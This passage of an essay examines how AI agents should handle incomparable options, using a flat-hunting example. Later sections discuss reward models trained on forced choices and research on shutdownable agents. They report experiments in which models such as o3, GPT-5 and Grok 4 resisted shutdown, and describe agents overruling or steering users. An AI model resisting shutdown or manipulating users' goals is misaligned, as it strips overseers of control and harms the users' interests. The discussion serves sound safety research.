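The ends of a range are as hard to justify as a single exact weight, and they affect the result. Lowering the bottom weight from 0.45 to 0.44 raises the price score that A needs from about 8.9 to 9.1, a change as large as the improvement from A to A+. At 0.4, A would need a score above 10, so no rent cut would be enough. An engineer who widens the range to be cautious also decides how much landlords must improve their flats before the agent responds.

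The user could instead set the range by naming one rent at which they would definitely take A and another at which they would definitely take B. But people's answers may depend on which rents the agent lists.

The sharp edges also create a new threshold. At a price score of 8.88 the agent has no preference between A and B, and at 8.90 it prefers A. A designer could soften this by running many models and reporting how many rank each flat higher. The user could then see that the lower rent had brought A closer to beating B without settling the choice, as in Broome's account of borderline cases.

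An agent can't tell why its models disagree from the disagreement alone. Wang contrasts his method, which assumes that several weights are acceptable, with robust optimization, which assumes that one is correct but unknown, but the arithmetic can be the same. His method also classifies A against B as a hard choice for a user who gives price and location exactly equal weight and is therefore indifferent, because it treats two flats as equal only when they have identical scores on both attributes. So the agent needs another source of information, most obviously the user.

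### What should the agent do next?

If A, A+ and B are all on the list, the agent can discard A, but it still has to decide how to handle A+ and B. Chang recommends that a machine facing a hard choice stop and wait for a person to decide. This suits flat-hunting, where answering a question takes the user a few seconds. Wang points out that waiting would be dangerous in a self-driving car and would often defeat the purpose of automation.

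A machine also has to be willing to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that can act, defer to a person or do nothing. The robot learns what the person wants from the preferences they express. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under their supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it also represents its own uncertainty about what they want. An agent that treats a weight of 0.5 as certain may overrule a tenant who chooses B over A+.

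Picking at random is faster. Wang accepts it for a holiday but not for Sartre's student, whereas Chang thinks there is always something wrong with picking arbitrarily between options on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren say treating both options as good enough and flipping a coin is "worth a closer look". A coin flip seems reasonable for A+ and B if the user has agreed to it. The agent should use a proper random-number generator, because a language model asked to pick may favor a flat for its street name or its place on the list. Wang adds that randomizing makes it harder to hold an agent accountable, because the choice no longer follows from the agent's internal states. But the company that decided to use a coin can still be held accountable for that decision.

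For someone who already has a flat, the agent could treat that flat as the default and recommend moving only when every model favors the new one. This saves moving costs and prevents the two swaps that turn A+ into A. But if the tenant lives in B, the landlord could exploit this rule by raising the rent until B's price score fell from 4 to about 3.3, the point at which all three models would favor A+. The rule also gives no guidance to first-time renters, and treating the first listing as their default would only introduce position bias.

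### Can a machine commit itself?

Chang thinks that people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that machines can do this, because making a commitment, like making a promise, requires an authority over one's own life that robots lack. A robot may end up doing one thing or the other, but that doesn't create a reason the way a person's promise does.

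Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that designers can't easily commit on a robot's behalf. If designers program a robot always to choose B over A, it no longer treats that choice as hard, and it may face a new hard choice between B and A+. Designers may also lack the standing to make the commitment, just as anyone but the chair lacks the authority to run a meeting. Users have authority over their own choices, but Laitinen and Sahlgren think an autonomous robot's decisions are no longer the user's choices. The robot could phone the user each time, but that would make it less autonomous.

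The new hard choices are a weaker objection than they seem. Suppose the user commits to leaning towards location and narrows the range of weights on price to 0.45–0.48. The agent then prefers B to A+. Before the commitment, it had no preference between B and any flat with A's location and a price score between about 7.3 and 8.9. Afterwards, it has no preference only if the price score is between about 8.3 and 8.9, a range almost two thirds smaller. The commitment is also the user's own, even if the agent applies it.

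Wang asks whether an agent could revise its own objectives, as a person might when reconsidering their priorities. He knows of no technology that lets an agent do this the way people do. Programs that modify their own goals do so within limits that people designed. If an agent had more freedom, its choices might carry more weight than a coin toss, and it might be easier to hold accountable. But its goals could also drift away from the user's and become harder to trace. Wang leaves the question open. A tenant looking for a flat, at least, seems unlikely to gain much from an agent that decides for itself to give location more weight.

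### When nobody can answer "neither"

To train a language model, developers often ask annotators to pick the better of two answers. They then train a reward model to predict these choices, and train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Benavoli and colleagues object that annotators usually have to choose one answer even if they find the two incomparable.

To see how this affects the reward model, suppose a tenant makes each of three comparisons 100 times. The tenant always picks A+ over A, but picks B half the time when it is compared with either A or A+. A standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to shopping agents, but with only two options and with rewards in place of utilities.

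No rewards fit these answers exactly, because the even splits require all three flats to have the same reward, but A+ must have a higher reward than A. The best-fitting rewards place A+ 0.76 above B and B 0.76 above A. They imply that the tenant will choose A+ over B 68% of the time, although the true rate was 50%. An agent that maximized these rewards would always take A+ over B and B over A, even though the tenant had no preference in either case.

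Forcing people to choose can also make an AI agent less likely to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a robot, because they may choose differently each time. The robot has less reason to defer to someone whose choices look like mistakes, so an agent could stop asking the tenant if they waver between A and B.

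An obvious remedy is to let annotators decline to choose. *DPO Unchained* (2025) describes a model of choice for preference training that allows abstentions, with rules to keep them consistent with the other answers. Wang doubts that annotators could reliably use a button marked "incommensurable", because few people distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. A plain "can't choose" button is easier to use, but annotators might press it for any of these reasons or out of boredom. Asking again with one answer slightly improved would help to rule out indifference, though not uncertainty.

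*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better preference data wouldn't be enough. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a list of choices doesn't record. Preferences also change over time, and sometimes adapt to bad circumstances. An annotator who judges how well an answer follows instructions isn't judging what would be good for the user's life. The paper therefore proposes aligning each system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on. Wang replies that such standards can conflict too, so hard choices would remain. He is right, but a standard can also specify how to handle a conflict, for example by requiring a letting agent to ask the client.

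Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a single reward acceptable for systems with a narrow task, such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving math homework, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another. But choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona is part of planning travel, and Wang finds it hard. A narrow task limits the damage that a wrong weighting of values can do, but doesn't guarantee that the user has a weighting.

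### An agent that doesn't mind being switched off

Some researchers want agents to ignore improvements. Thornley considers an agent that can protect its shutdown button, press it or leave it alone. He assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button. He then proves that the agent will protect the button if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and press it if it prefers the outcome of shutting down. So the agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

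Indifference between staying on and being shut down wouldn't be enough, because even a slight gain from staying on would give the agent a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. The agent needs a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that remains when one option gets slightly better, and this gap must remain however large the improvement is.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until the agent shuts down. Their training method reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length and doing its task, such as collecting coins, as well as it can in each run. They score agents on two measures:

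- **Neutrality** is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the chance of a run of length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- **Usefulness** is the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

Simple agents trained this way learned to do well on both measures in small grid worlds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the behavior carried over to new situations. On grids not used in training, their agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave them an unfamiliar task in which they could pay to influence when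 shutdown happened.

| Language model | Average chance of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.59, 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.00 |

The second column of results is encouraging because it suggests that the trained models almost never favored interfering. But an operator cares about how often a model interferes, and a 0.30 chance is far too high for a safety measure. Cullen and colleagues describe their results as early evidence.

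### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't capture what an agent loses by being neutral between run lengths. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or ten if it first extends the run. A neutral agent chooses each option half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while a conventional agent always extends the run and gets ten. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because each collects every coin available in the time it has. The loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins. The gains of 11% and 18% are on the same measure, so they don't resolve this objection. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their measure and ordinary usefulness.

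The drawback may be smaller outside the grid, because the people running an agent can extend its work themselves. But they would still be worse off if the agent sometimes chose to finish early.

Thorstad also questions whether this drawback is necessary. Thornley's theorem covers an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes could prefer to comply even if it would otherwise prefer to keep working. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

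The experiments he reviews give some support to both sides. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that they were about to shut down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal. But Thorstad's argument relies on the agent caring about people's wishes, and a preferential gap is appealing because it might work even if training fails to make the agent care.

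Benavoli and colleagues propose a different design that doesn't need a gap. It gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. The agent can then have complete preferences, but they concede that the priority is hard to learn from preference data.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend Thornley's idea from shutdown to changes of task. An agent that adds up its rewards across tasks has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. A flat-hunting agent might persuade a tenant to stop caring about location, because cheap flats are easier to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the agent complete preferences within each sequence of tasks but none between sequences. The agent would still choose A+ over A for a tenant who wanted a low rent, but would have no reason to change what the tenant asked for. They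 add that it remains unclear how to build such agents at scale.
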